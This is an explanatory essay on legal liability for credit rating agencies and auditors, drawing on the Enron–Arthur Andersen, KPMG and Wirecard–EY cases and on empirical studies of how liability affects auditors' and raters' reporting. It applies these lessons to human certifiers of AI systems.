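In 2013, the European Union gave investors and issuers a direct right to sue rating agencies, through Article 35a of its regulation on credit rating agencies. An agency is liable if it breaks one of the regulation's listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence, and the breach affects a rating. The rules cover topics such as conflicts of interest and rating methods. An investor must also show that it reasonably relied on the rating, with due care, in deciding to buy, keep or sell the security.

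The claimant therefore has to show what went wrong inside the agency, but does not have to prove that an opinion is false. The European Commission originally proposed making the agency prove it had followed the rules, but the final law put most of this burden on the claimant. An investor without access to the agency's files may find this very difficult. Ordinary negligence is not enough under the article, though national law may give claimants wider rights.

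### Which AI ratings might count as protected speech

No American court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects a rating of an AI system, so any answer has to be inferred from these cases.

A public scorecard that nobody commissioned probably has the strongest claim to protection. In the AI Safety Index, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades the leading developers. The grades are available to everyone, contribute to a public debate, and depend on how the graders weigh different safety practices. A large developer that sued over a bad grade would probably have to prove actual malice. The publisher could still be liable for a damaging false claim of fact, such as that a developer had never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, if it knew the claim was false. Broad protection for such scorecards would do little to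 weaken deterrence, because the publisher takes no fee from the developer and cannot block a release.

The defence is weaker for a private report that a developer commissions and shows to a few possible buyers. Its readers resemble the investors in *Cheyne* and may have no other way to learn what the evaluator saw. The defence would be weaker still if the evaluator had also advised the developer on how to make the model pass. If the developer publishes the report, the evaluator can argue that it has joined a public debate, as Moody's did when it published Compuware's rating. The client can avoid much of the uncertainty by writing the required tests into the contract, since even the *Compuware* majority would have enforced express terms.

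The CalPERS ruling could also lead these evaluators to prefer less access to models for fear of lawsuits, although outside assessments of AI most need better access. Confidential access gives an evaluator the kind of special knowledge that led the court to treat ratings as statements of fact. An evaluator that has read only public documents could more easily say it was just giving an opinion.

A certificate with legal effect is the least likely to get First Amendment protection. If a developer cannot release a model without one, the certifier is exercising a power as well as publishing its views. A claimant could argue that issuing a certificate carelessly is professional malpractice. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court gave malpractice as an example of conduct that states may regulate even though it involves speech. Such a certificate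 may also be easier to prove false, especially if the law requires the certifier to run particular tests and state the results.

This conclusion is not certain. Credit ratings had legal effects too, and Batchelder still treated Compuware's rating as protected speech. If a law requires only that a developer take "reasonable" precautions, honest experts could disagree about whether it did, just as analysts disagree about a bond. But none of the credit rating cases involved a physical injury, and Hanberry's claim over the slippery shoes went ahead even though Hearst argued that it had only given an opinion. A court would probably be at least as unsympathetic to an AI certifier whose mistake injured someone.

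Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by licensing only certifiers that agree to be liable for careless work. This would fit Rogers's view that people can voluntarily accept limits on their speech, though a certifier might challenge the condition as unconstitutional. Certifiers could also refuse to apply, as the rating agencies refused their consent in 2010. Very few organisations can test frontier models, and if all of them refused, the regulator would have to delay new models or waive the requirement.

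## What did the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron show?

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Nine months later it stopped auditing listed companies. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had never worked on Enron. No other large auditor has lost so much over a client's false accounts. But prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice, not with a bad audit, and no jury decided whether its audits of Enron were careless or dishonest.

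### A client worth $52 million a year

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen took in about $9.3 billion worldwide in 2001, roughly 180 times as much as it got from Enron. If approving Enron's accounts created even a 1% chance of losing the whole firm, Andersen would have been better off without the client. But the career of David Duncan, the partner who led the Enron team, depended heavily on keeping Enron happy.

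Andersen had just paid for approving other clients' false accounts. In the spring of 2001 it agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of Sunbeam, which made household appliances. In June it settled with the SEC over Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Andersen paid a $7 million fine, which was the SEC's largest against an accounting firm at the time and equal to about seven weeks of fees from Enron. A court also ordered Andersen not to break securities law again.

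Some people at Andersen were worried about Enron. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to drop it as a client. They kept it, and someone wrote in an email about the meeting that Enron's fees to Andersen might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, objected to several of Enron's deals. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron work.

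The worst problem concerned the Raptors, companies that Enron had set up to keep investment losses out of its own accounts. When some of them no longer had enough assets to cover the losses, Duncan's team let Enron assess the Raptors as a group, so that the healthier ones hid the shortfall in the others. Andersen's experts called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The firm had people who could spot bad accounting, but it let the partner closest to the client overrule them.

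### From "highly probable" to the shredder

In August 2001 Enron's chief executive resigned unexpectedly, and a senior accountant at the company warned its chairman and Andersen of looming accounting scandals. The SEC opened an informal inquiry. Andersen formed a crisis team, which included Nancy Temple, one of its lawyers. On 9 October she wrote in her notes that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".

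The next day Michael Odom, a partner who supervised Duncan, told 89 employees to follow the firm's policy on documents. Under the policy, they were to keep only what supported their work, but they were forbidden to destroy anything related to threatened litigation. Odom said that if they destroyed something under the policy and a lawsuit was filed the following day, "that's great", because anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable".

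Enron announced a $1.01 billion charge against earnings on 16 October and called it "non-recurring". Andersen had told Enron it doubted this description. Temple then suggested that Duncan delete wording that might show Andersen had concluded the announcement was misleading. On 19 October Andersen received a copy of the SEC's letter asking Enron for documents. Four days later Duncan told his team to comply with the document policy, and they began destroying large quantities of paper and computer files.

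Some colleagues tried to warn Duncan. One saw him shredding on 26 October and told him that this "wouldn't be the best time in the world" to do it. On 31 October Duncan began to destroy a document marked "smoking gun" in front of one of the firm's own investigators and said, "we don't need this". The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen. By then Enron had announced that it would correct several years of accounts.

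Duncan's team plainly feared an investigation, but too late to improve the audit. The fear instead gave them a reason to destroy the evidence, since a claimant is less likely to win without the auditor's working papers. The threat of liability can therefore lead auditors to conceal evidence unless the penalty for destroying records is worse than the penalty for what they contain.

### Why the Supreme Court reversed the conviction

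Andersen publicly admitted the shredding on 10 January 2002. In March a grand jury indicted the firm on one count of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold or alter documents needed in official proceedings. The trial jury deliberated for seven days and reported that it could not agree. The judge told the jurors to keep trying, and three days later, on 15 June, they found Andersen guilty. Several jurors said afterwards that Temple's suggestion about the wording, rather than the shredding, had persuaded them.

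The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction on 31 May 2005. It held that the trial judge had explained the crime to the jury incorrectly in two ways, but it did not find Andersen innocent.

The trial judge's instructions let the jury convict Andersen without finding that it knew it was doing wrong. The law applied to anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded others to withhold documents, which Chief Justice Rehnquist read as covering only people conscious of doing wrong. A manager can normally tell staff to follow a valid document policy, even one meant partly to keep information from the government. But the judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". At the prosecutors' request, the judge had also removed "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and let the jury convict if Andersen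 meant only to "impede" the government's fact-finding. People can do that innocently, for example by advising a relative not to answer questions.

The instructions also let the jury convict without linking the shredding to any particular official proceeding. The law required Andersen to have had in mind a proceeding that the documents might affect, even if it had not yet started.

The court sent the case back, and the Justice Department dropped it in November 2005. A properly instructed jury might still have convicted Andersen, given Temple's notes and the firm's ban on destroying documents when litigation threatened. But by 2005 the firm had only about 200 employees left, who mostly dealt with lawsuits.

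### The indictment, the clients and the lawsuits

The conviction made Andersen's closure legally certain, because the SEC does not let convicted felons audit listed companies. The firm stopped auditing them on 31 August 2002, but it had lost much of its business before the verdict.

Merck, Delta Air Lines and Freddie Mac dismissed Andersen even before the indictment became public on 14 March. The SEC continued to accept the firm's audits after that date, subject to conditions, so clients could legally have stayed, but hundreds left. Even a company that trusted its audit team had good reason to leave, because it risked having no auditor by the end of the year. Andersen's partners and foreign affiliates then began joining rival firms, often taking their clients with them.

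Lawsuits over Enron had not yet produced any judgment, but they made a rescue harder. Andersen's merger talks with rivals in March failed partly because the rivals feared inheriting its liabilities. In February, Andersen had reportedly offered Enron's shareholders and creditors about $750 million, a payment it might have survived if its clients had stayed.

The scandal, the prosecution and the civil claims made one another worse. The order of events suggests that Andersen was in serious trouble before the indictment, and that the indictment turned that trouble into a collapse. Nobody can know whether the firm would have survived if it had not been indicted.

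### What Enron's investors recovered

Andersen's collapse also reduced what it could pay the people who had relied on its audits. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion in their main class action, nearly all of it from banks that had helped finance or arrange Enron's deals.

| Who paid | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce | $2.4 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | $2.2 billion |
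| Citigroup | $2 billion |
| Arthur Andersen's American firm | $72.5 million |
| Andersen Worldwide | $32 million |

The two Andersen bodies together paid about 1.5% of the total, or about 15 cents for every $100 of market value Enron had lost since its 2000 peak of almost $70 billion. That lost value overstates what investors could have claimed, since some had bought their shares at lower prices, but Andersen's payment would be small relative to any reasonable estimate of their losses.

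These sums do not measure how much each party was to blame. The three banks had far more money than Andersen, and they settled in 2005. Merrill Lynch, Credit Suisse and Barclays kept fighting, and in 2007 a federal appeals court held that they had at most aided Enron's fraud. Under the *Central Bank of Denver* decision, private investors cannot sue over such aid. These last three banks paid the class nothing in that case.

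Andersen's legal form also protected its partners. In a traditional partnership, creditors can pursue each partner's house and savings if the firm cannot pay. Andersen's American firm was a limited liability partnership, so creditors could generally reach only the firm's assets and those of partners personally responsible for the wrongdoing. Partners lost the capital they had invested in Andersen, and many retired partners lost pension payments, but the rest of their wealth was mostly safe. Andersen's firms in each country were separate legal entities, which made it hard for American claimants to collect from partners abroad. Limited liability gives each partner less reason to watch the others, although only studies of the partnership form can show how much this affects their audits.

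### Did investors lose faith in Andersen's other audits?

Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, used the share prices of Andersen's other clients to test whether the scandal had damaged the firm's reputation. If investors had stopped trusting Andersen's audits, they should have paid less for shares in the companies it audited.

The study covered 284 Andersen clients in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies. It measured share price changes that general market movements could not explain. In the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding, its clients lost about 2% of their value on average. Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002) presented the loss as $37.1 million, but that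 was the average per client. The total for all 284 was more than $10 billion.

Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, offered another explanation. Oil prices fell sharply in the same few days, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other large auditors. Suppose oil shares fall by 4% and other shares do not move. If oil companies make up a quarter of Andersen's clients but a tenth of its rivals', Andersen's clients will lose 1% on average and its rivals' clients 0.4%, even if investors don't care who audited them. Oil prices would also explain why clients in Houston did worst. After allowing for oil prices and industry, Nelson and colleagues found little evidence that the shredding had damaged trust in Andersen's audits. Two other pieces of bad news about Andersen and Enron also gave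 little support for such an effect.

This is a serious objection, because the original result depends on three days of trading. The indictment gave researchers another date to examine. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou found in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* that the shares of Andersen's clients fell when news of it came out. They fell further for clients whose fees suggested that Andersen was less independent of them, which fits a loss of trust. But investors may also have been reacting to the cost of finding a new auditor, or to Andersen no longer being able to pay if its clients' accounts turned out to be wrong.

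The clients that left Andersen before the indictment are probably better evidence than the share price studies that its name had become a burden. Those studies cannot reliably measure how large the burden was.

### Why prosecutors spared KPMG

Andersen's fate shows that a scandal can destroy even a very large auditor. It does not show whether fear of such a fate makes auditors careful, because Andersen's partners had little reason to expect it. No prosecution had ever closed an accounting firm of that size. They knew about penalties like the Sunbeam settlement and the Waste Management fine, and they still approved Enron's accounts, so the threat of penalties did not always work. But we can't judge from one failure how often it did, because we rarely hear about the false accounts that auditors refused to sign.

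After 2002, both auditors and prosecutors knew that an indictment could destroy an audit firm. In 2005, prosecutors had to decide what to do about KPMG, which admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that had helped rich clients avoid about $2.5 billion in tax. In August, three months after the Supreme Court's ruling on Andersen, KPMG agreed to pay $456 million, restrict its tax business and accept an outside monitor. In return, prosecutors postponed the criminal charge, and they dropped it in January 2007 after KPMG had complied. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy.

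Andersen's closure had left only four firms able to audit most very large companies: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In 2002 their clients accounted for about 99% of the sales of all listed American companies. A multinational bank needs an auditor with offices in dozens of countries, and it may not be able to use a firm that already sells it consulting. If KPMG had closed as well, some companies might have had no real choice of auditor. Prosecutors would have found it much easier to close KPMG if it had been one of twenty such firms.

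The settlement still cost KPMG roughly three and a half times the $128 million or so it had earned in fees from the shelters. If KPMG had expected this penalty, the shelters would have lost money on average whenever the chance of getting caught was above 28%. The danger of an indictment also gave the firm a strong reason to confess and settle. The case concerned tax advice, not audits, but prosecutors face the same problem with any crime by one of the four firms. They can threaten to close the firm, but it can guess that they are very reluctant to do so.

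A regulator would have the same difficulty with AI certifiers, because so few organisations can test frontier models. Large fines or bans on particular individuals would be more believable threats.

### Inspectors instead of peers

Before Enron, American audit firms mostly checked one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's audit practice in 2001 and gave it a favourable report, which came out a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, under the SEC. The board sets auditing standards, registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and punishes those that break the rules. Each year it inspects every firm with more than 100 listed clients.

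An inspector can find a careless audit before any investor loses money, and does not have to prove a loss, a duty of care or reliance, so bad work is more likely to have consequences. The Act also reduced what an auditor could gain by going along with a client. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it required a committee of the client's independent directors to hire the auditor. It also required the lead partner to hand over the client after five years, so that no career would depend on one company for as long as Duncan's had.

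Congress also responded to the shredding in the Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even if the investigation has not begun.

But the client still pays the auditor, and inspectors look at only a sample of audits. Former KPMG staff exploited this by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and improving those files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. The staff evidently feared the inspections, but they found an easier way to pass them than auditing every client well.

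### EY's ten years at Wirecard

The audits of Wirecard, a German payments company, were a test of whether auditors had learned these lessons. They took place after the profession had watched Andersen collapse, and German auditors also had a public regulator. EY audited Wirecard from 2009 to 2019, according to heise's *Wirecard scandal*, and gave it clean opinions year after year. Journalists and investors raised doubts about its accounts for much of that time.

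In June 2020, EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts. Wirecard then said that about €1.9 billion supposedly held in accounts abroad was "highly unlikely" to exist, and it filed for insolvency a few days later (Degen, 2026). For several earlier years, EY had reportedly relied on a trustee's statements without asking the bank whether the money was there. If so, the failure resembles PwC's at Colonial Bank. EY has said that an elaborate fraud deceived it.

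Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other "public-interest" clients for two years. It also fined five individual auditors. The ban did not affect EY's existing clients, though Commerzbank and the state-owned bank KfW had already decided to replace the firm. The regulator's head had lost his job after admitting to trading Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work.

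The civil claims are much larger and have moved slowly. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued EY for €1.5 billion in Stuttgart, according to PYMNTS's *Wirecard's Insolvency Manager Files Lawsuit Against EY in Germany*. In December 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof largely upheld his separate demand for EY's files on its audits and on an earlier forensic investigation. Those files could matter a great deal, because German law at the time capped what a merely careless auditor owed its client, so Jaffé needs to prove something worse than carelessness to recover the full amount. Lawmakers have since changed the cap.

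Shareholders have little hope of getting money from Wirecard itself. Buse's *Federal Court of Justice confirms* puts the company's remaining assets at about €650 million, against claims of €15.4 billion. Shareholders made about €8.5 billion of these claims, and the Bundesgerichtshof ruled in November 2025 that other creditors must be paid first. EY is the obvious alternative source of money because it is solvent.

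Thousands of Wirecard investors had hoped to use a model case, in which a court settles questions common to many claims at once. In February 2025 a Bavarian court held that claims against EY did not belong in the case. As dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* explains, such cases are only for claims over false information given to the capital market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts and EY's audit opinions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since confirmed the ruling, although EY knew when it wrote the opinions that Wirecard would publish them.

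Investors can still sue EY separately, but the Bundesgerichtshof pointed out that EY would be liable to them only for intentional harm that offends good morals, which is much harder to prove than negligence. German courts can treat extreme recklessness as enough to meet that test. Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025) had predicted that damages from EY would become a distant prospect if investors lost their appeal. The investors' lawyers at Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach disagree. Their *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) calls the evidence against EY overwhelming and says that suits frozen during the model case can now resume and should end in 2027. It also accuses EY of having begun to move capital out of investors' reach in early 2024.

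The criminal trial has also been slow. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other defendants have been on trial since December 2022, and Braun denies the charges. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Wirecard* (2026).

Andersen closed within a year of Enron's bankruptcy, before anyone had proved in court that its audits were negligent. Wirecard's auditor, EY, is still one of the four largest audit firms in the world more than six years after Wirecard's insolvency, and shareholders' suits against it are only now restarting. For the threat of being sued to make an EY partner check Wirecard's bank balances more carefully in 2015, the partner would have had to care about a judgment that might come twelve years later, if at all.

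## Does the risk of liability make auditors and raters more careful?

AI certification is too new for anyone to have measured how certifiers respond to the threat of lawsuits. But auditors and rating agencies have faced that threat for decades, and courts and lawmakers have sometimes suddenly strengthened or weakened it, so researchers can check whether the work of auditors or agencies changed afterward.

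The main difficulty in studying this question is that outsiders rarely see an auditor's files, so researchers have to judge its care from what it publishes. Many studies count *going-concern warnings*, in which an auditor says it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. A warning may annoy the client and frighten its lenders, but it makes the auditor harder to sue if the company fails. Auditors that fear lawsuits should therefore give more warnings.

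### Bankruptcies before and after 1995

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder to sue the auditors of listed companies by requiring investors to set out specific facts at the start of a case. It also reduced what many auditors would have to pay if they lost. Suppose investors lose $30 million, the client is bankrupt, and a jury finds the auditor 20% responsible. Before the Act, the auditor could have had to pay the whole $30 million. Afterwards, it would generally owe something closer to its 20% share, $6 million, unless it had knowingly broken the law.

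*Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined the last audit reports of 383 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. Auditors were less likely to have warned of trouble after the 1995 Reform Act than before it, after allowing for each company's size and financial condition. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) adds that the drop occurred among companies with few signs of financial stress, where auditors had more room for judgement. A company with years of losses would probably have received a warning before or after the Act.

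The result fits the theory, but the study has two weaknesses. Every company in it went bankrupt, so it cannot show whether auditors also gave fewer false alarms to companies that survived. And the Act applied to the auditors of all listed companies at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) makes this criticism of several other studies of the Act. It points out that the large American firms also became limited liability partnerships at about the same time, so either change could explain a difference in their work. The economic boom of the late 1990s may also have made auditors more optimistic.

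### New Jersey, California and everyone else

American states differ in which third parties can sue a careless auditor and in how defendants share the damages, which allows a better comparison. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn about financially distressed clients in states where auditors faced more liability.

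Those states might differ in other ways, so the study also looked at two sudden changes in the law. California's highest court took away most third parties' negligence claims in *Bily* (1992), and New Jersey's legislature did much the same in 1995. Auditors then became less likely to warn about distressed clients in those two states, relative to clients elsewhere. Comparing the states this way removes nationwide trends. Suppose auditors warned about 40 of every 100 distressed companies in New Jersey before the change and 30 afterwards, while the number elsewhere fell from 40 to 36. The study would attribute six of the drop of ten to the new law.

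This is stronger evidence that liability affects what auditors report. A court narrowed liability in one state and a heavily lobbied legislature narrowed it in the other three years apart, so a single unrelated event is unlikely to explain the changes in reporting in both states. The effect is a little surprising, because most investors who sue auditors sue in federal court, where these state rules matter less. Auditors may have been thinking of lawsuits from lenders.

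Studies of other outcomes also suggest that the risk of liability makes auditors more careful. Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, used 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004 of the money that private insurers had set aside for future claims. They expected auditors to insist on more cautious figures in states that made it easier for third parties to sue them, and they report evidence that state liability rules affected auditors' behaviour. According to Fox School of Business' *What happens when auditors are sued?*, Barbara Su and her co-authors found that a higher risk of litigation led auditors to do better work and helped their clients to borrow. Lenders may have trusted those audits more, but they may also have valued being able to sue the auditor.

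An auditor can give more warnings without knowing more about its clients. *There's No Place Like Home* notes that researchers have repeatedly found that auditors gave warnings before only about half of bankruptcies. An auditor could raise that proportion by warning about every shaky company, including the many that will survive. Similarly, an insurer that sets aside far too much money has inaccurate accounts, even if they look prudent.

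### Better ratings or just lower ones?

Researchers can separate accuracy from pessimism in credit ratings because everyone can later see which borrowers defaulted. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors to begin fraud claims against rating agencies and for the SEC to punish the agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied 26,625 rating announcements about the bonds of American nonfinancial companies from January 2006 to May 2012. About 8,000 of them came after the Act.

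An agency that lowers a bond's rating from just above the junk line to just below it may have investigated more thoroughly and found a weakness. Or it may want protection in case the company fails, since investors sue over ratings that were too high and almost never over ratings that were too low. Because lower ratings fit both explanations, Dimitrov and colleagues needed other tests to distinguish them.

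The study first looked at what happened to the companies. If the agencies had become better at finding weak companies, the lower ratings should not have produced more *false warnings*, defined as junk ratings for bonds that did not default within a year. The study then looked at how market prices responded to downgrades. A downgrade based on new research gives investors new information, so prices should fall more when an agency announces it. Investors will give it less weight if they suspect the agency is only protecting itself.

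| | Result after the Act |
|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating | 1.19 times higher |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times higher |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 0.65%, down from 1.02% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 1.25%, down from 2.46% |

The first two results compare similar companies. A bond with a 50% chance of a junk rating before the Act would have had about a 54% chance afterwards. The chance of a false warning rose by about 14 percentage points for a typical rating. Markets reacted to upgrades much as before, which makes it less likely that investors had stopped caring about ratings.

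Dimitrov and colleagues also checked whether the changes were larger in industries where Fitch, a rival of Moody's and S&P, had few customers, because earlier research had found that the two agencies protected their reputations more there. In the quarter of cases where Fitch's market share was lowest, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold, compared with 1.35-fold elsewhere. A general change in the economy is unlikely to explain this difference.

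The study has weaknesses. A junk rating doesn't mean that default is expected within a year, and most junk bonds survive that long, so even a perfect agency would give many "false warnings" by this definition. The results were similar when the window was extended to two years and when only lower grades were counted, but defaults were still rare. The raw share of false warnings fell after the Act, from about 45% of ratings to 39%, as companies recovered from the recession. The increase appears only after adjusting for companies' improved finances, so it depends on how well the statistical model made that adjustment. Fear of the SEC may also have influenced the agencies as much as fear of lawsuits from investors.

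Another limit matters more for certifiers. The study could not test whether the agencies had become better at avoiding their worst kind of mistake, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, before or after the Act. It also left out the mortgage-backed securities whose ratings had failed badly before 2008, partly because private sales of them had collapsed.

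Other studies disagree about how widely the agencies became more cautious. *The impact of the Dodd Frank act on the informational content* found that Fitch's ratings also had less effect on the market after the Act. But *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. States very rarely default, so S&P may have seen little legal danger in rating them well. That would fit defensive behaviour, but so would many other patterns. Liability does not seem to make agencies pessimistic about everyone they rate.

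### When it is safer to refuse

An AI certifier that fears lawsuits could respond as the rating agencies seem to have done with companies. Suppose it examines 100 systems, ten of which are unsafe. At first it refuses 20, including eight of the unsafe ones. Then a court makes a rival pay a huge sum for a wrongful approval, and the certifier starts refusing 40, including nine of the unsafe ones. The change stops one more unsafe system but also holds back 19 more safe ones.

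The certifier's refusals also become weaker evidence that a system is unsafe. At first 40% of the systems it refused were unsafe, but that share has dropped to under 23%. Developers and regulators may start to ignore refusals, just as bond investors reacted less to downgrades. A certifier can do all this without running any extra tests, and refusing borderline systems may even be a way to avoid the cost of testing them properly.

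Some of the harm falls on people who had no say in the matter. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings, apparently because they feared another downgrade. A small AI developer might likewise drop a useful medical product because it expects a nervous certifier to reject it.

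But a false alarm is sometimes worth its cost. If holding back a safe system costs $10 million on average, the 19 extra refusals cost $190 million. That is too much to spend on stopping one hiring tool that would have cost applicants $5 million in wages, but it is worth spending to stop a system that would have caused $1 billion of harm. So defensive caution is a much weaker objection to liability for certifiers of the most dangerous systems than for certifiers of ordinary software. Even for dangerous systems, though, a certifier that tested thoroughly might have stopped the same nine unsafe systems with far fewer false alarms.

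### Higher fees and safer clients

Auditors can also reduce their legal risk before the audit begins. According to *Examining the current legal environment*, American accounting firms generally assess a potential client's risks before taking it on. They drop many risky clients, charge higher fees and spend more time examining evidence. Only the extra examination improves an audit, although higher fees can help pay for it.

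Researchers could study what happens when auditors become safer from lawsuits after Britain let audit firms become limited liability partnerships from 2001. In these partnerships, as in Arthur Andersen's American firm, a partner's negligence put that partner's personal wealth at risk but not the other partners'.

This could make audits better or worse. Partners have less reason to watch one another, but each has more reason to be careful with their own audits, because careful work now reliably protects their savings.

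Lennox and Li followed 95 British audit firms from 1999 to 2008, 38 of which switched from unlimited to limited liability. Their data covered 392,987 audits, nearly all of private companies. They compared the change in each firm that switched with the change over the same years in firms that had not. They found no significant difference in how often auditors qualified their opinions, in signs that clients were manipulating their profits, or in fees. The firms that switched did not lose clients.

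The switching firms' mix of clients did change, however, with listed companies' share rising by about 0.6 percentage points by number and about 2.7 points by fees. Listed companies are riskier to audit because more people rely on their accounts and can sue. This gives some support to the California majority's fear in *Bily* that auditors would avoid risky clients if more people could sue them. The shift was small, but a certifier with only a few possible clients could not adjust in many small steps, because it would either examine a leading developer's model or decline to.

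Liability may still affect the quality of audits. The firms could still lose everything they owned, and careless partners could still lose their personal wealth. The firms also chose whether to switch, and manipulated profits are hard to detect from published accounts. Lennox and Li describe a study of Chinese audits between 2000 and 2004, which found that auditors in unlimited partnerships were more likely to qualify their opinions than auditors in limited liability companies, which protect even a negligent partner's personal wealth. China's weaker institutions might explain why the results differ. But the two studies together suggest that the person who signs the audit has to have something to lose, and that also putting innocent colleagues' wealth at risk adds little.

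Putting more of the risk on clients may also help. Some American states used to follow the *audit interference rule*, which let an auditor blame a careless client only if the client's carelessness had interfered with the audit. Several states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, so careless clients could expect to recover less from their auditors. According to Fox School of Business' *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hyun Jong Park and colleagues found that clients in those states paid higher audit fees and were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. They seem to have bought better audits once they could rely less on suing the auditor. An AI developer that expected to pay for its own model's failures might likewise want a stricter certifier.

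### Jurors who know how it ended

In the laboratory, researchers can change the liability rule and hold everything else constant, which is impossible with a new law. *Negligence versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (Dopuch and King, 1990) compared the two rules in an experimental market. Under strict liability, an auditor has a reason to go beyond the standard of care and do any extra check that saves more in damages than it costs, but may also need to charge much more for an audit.

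*An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability* (King and Schwartz, 2000) later tested each rule with two measures of damages, one based on the investor's actual loss and one that did not depend on how much the investor had put in. If an auditor must repay whatever an investor loses, the investor has less reason to hold back from a doubtful project. With a fixed sum, the investor would still bear the cost of investing more. Such experiments can test the logic of a rule, but their participants play for small sums and, unlike audit partners, have no career or long client relationship at stake.

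The law is supposed to judge an auditor's work by a standard that does not depend on how badly things turned out. But *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000), an experiment on jurors, found that the consequences of a failed audit can affect the standard of care to which they hold the auditor. This supports the *Bily* majority's worry that being careful does little to help an auditor if juries tend to blame the auditor whenever a client fails. An AI certifier could face the same problem after a severe accident.

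### The chimneys of Gujarat

Liability is only one way to give auditors a reason to report truthfully. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants.

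About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so auditors didn't depend on the plants for work or pay. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings, but the experiment gave no one a new right to sue them.

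Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, apparently because they had concluded that they could no longer rely on a false report. This modest reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

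This is the most convincing evidence in the field, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system and checked the auditors' readings against real measurements. It shows that auditors who lie because of how they are paid can start telling the truth within months. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. It also did not include lawsuits, so it does not show that they would have done worse.

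The job was also unusually easy to check. An engineer with the right equipment can measure the same chimney again, and the auditors already knew how to do it. A second team could similarly repeat an AI certifier's standard tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available. It would be much harder to check a judgement that the model would never help anyone build a weapon.

### From many bankruptcies to one catastrophe

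The studies of auditors and rating agencies mostly concern failures that happen every year. Auditors see companies go bankrupt and competitors get sued, so they can learn which shortcuts are dangerous. Andersen's partners had no earlier collapse on that scale to learn from, and an AI certifier deciding how much to spend to prevent a catastrophe would have even less experience to draw on.

An auditor's task also differs from an AI certifier's. An auditor deciding whether to warn about a weak company usually already has the worrying figures. The studies of state law suggest that liability makes auditors more willing to give the warning, especially if Geiger is right that the borderline cases change most. An AI certifier with a worrying test result is in much the same position. But its hardest problem may be a dangerous ability that none of its tests reveals. To find that, it would need to pay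 for research into better tests, which few audit firms need to do before warning that a client is running out of money.

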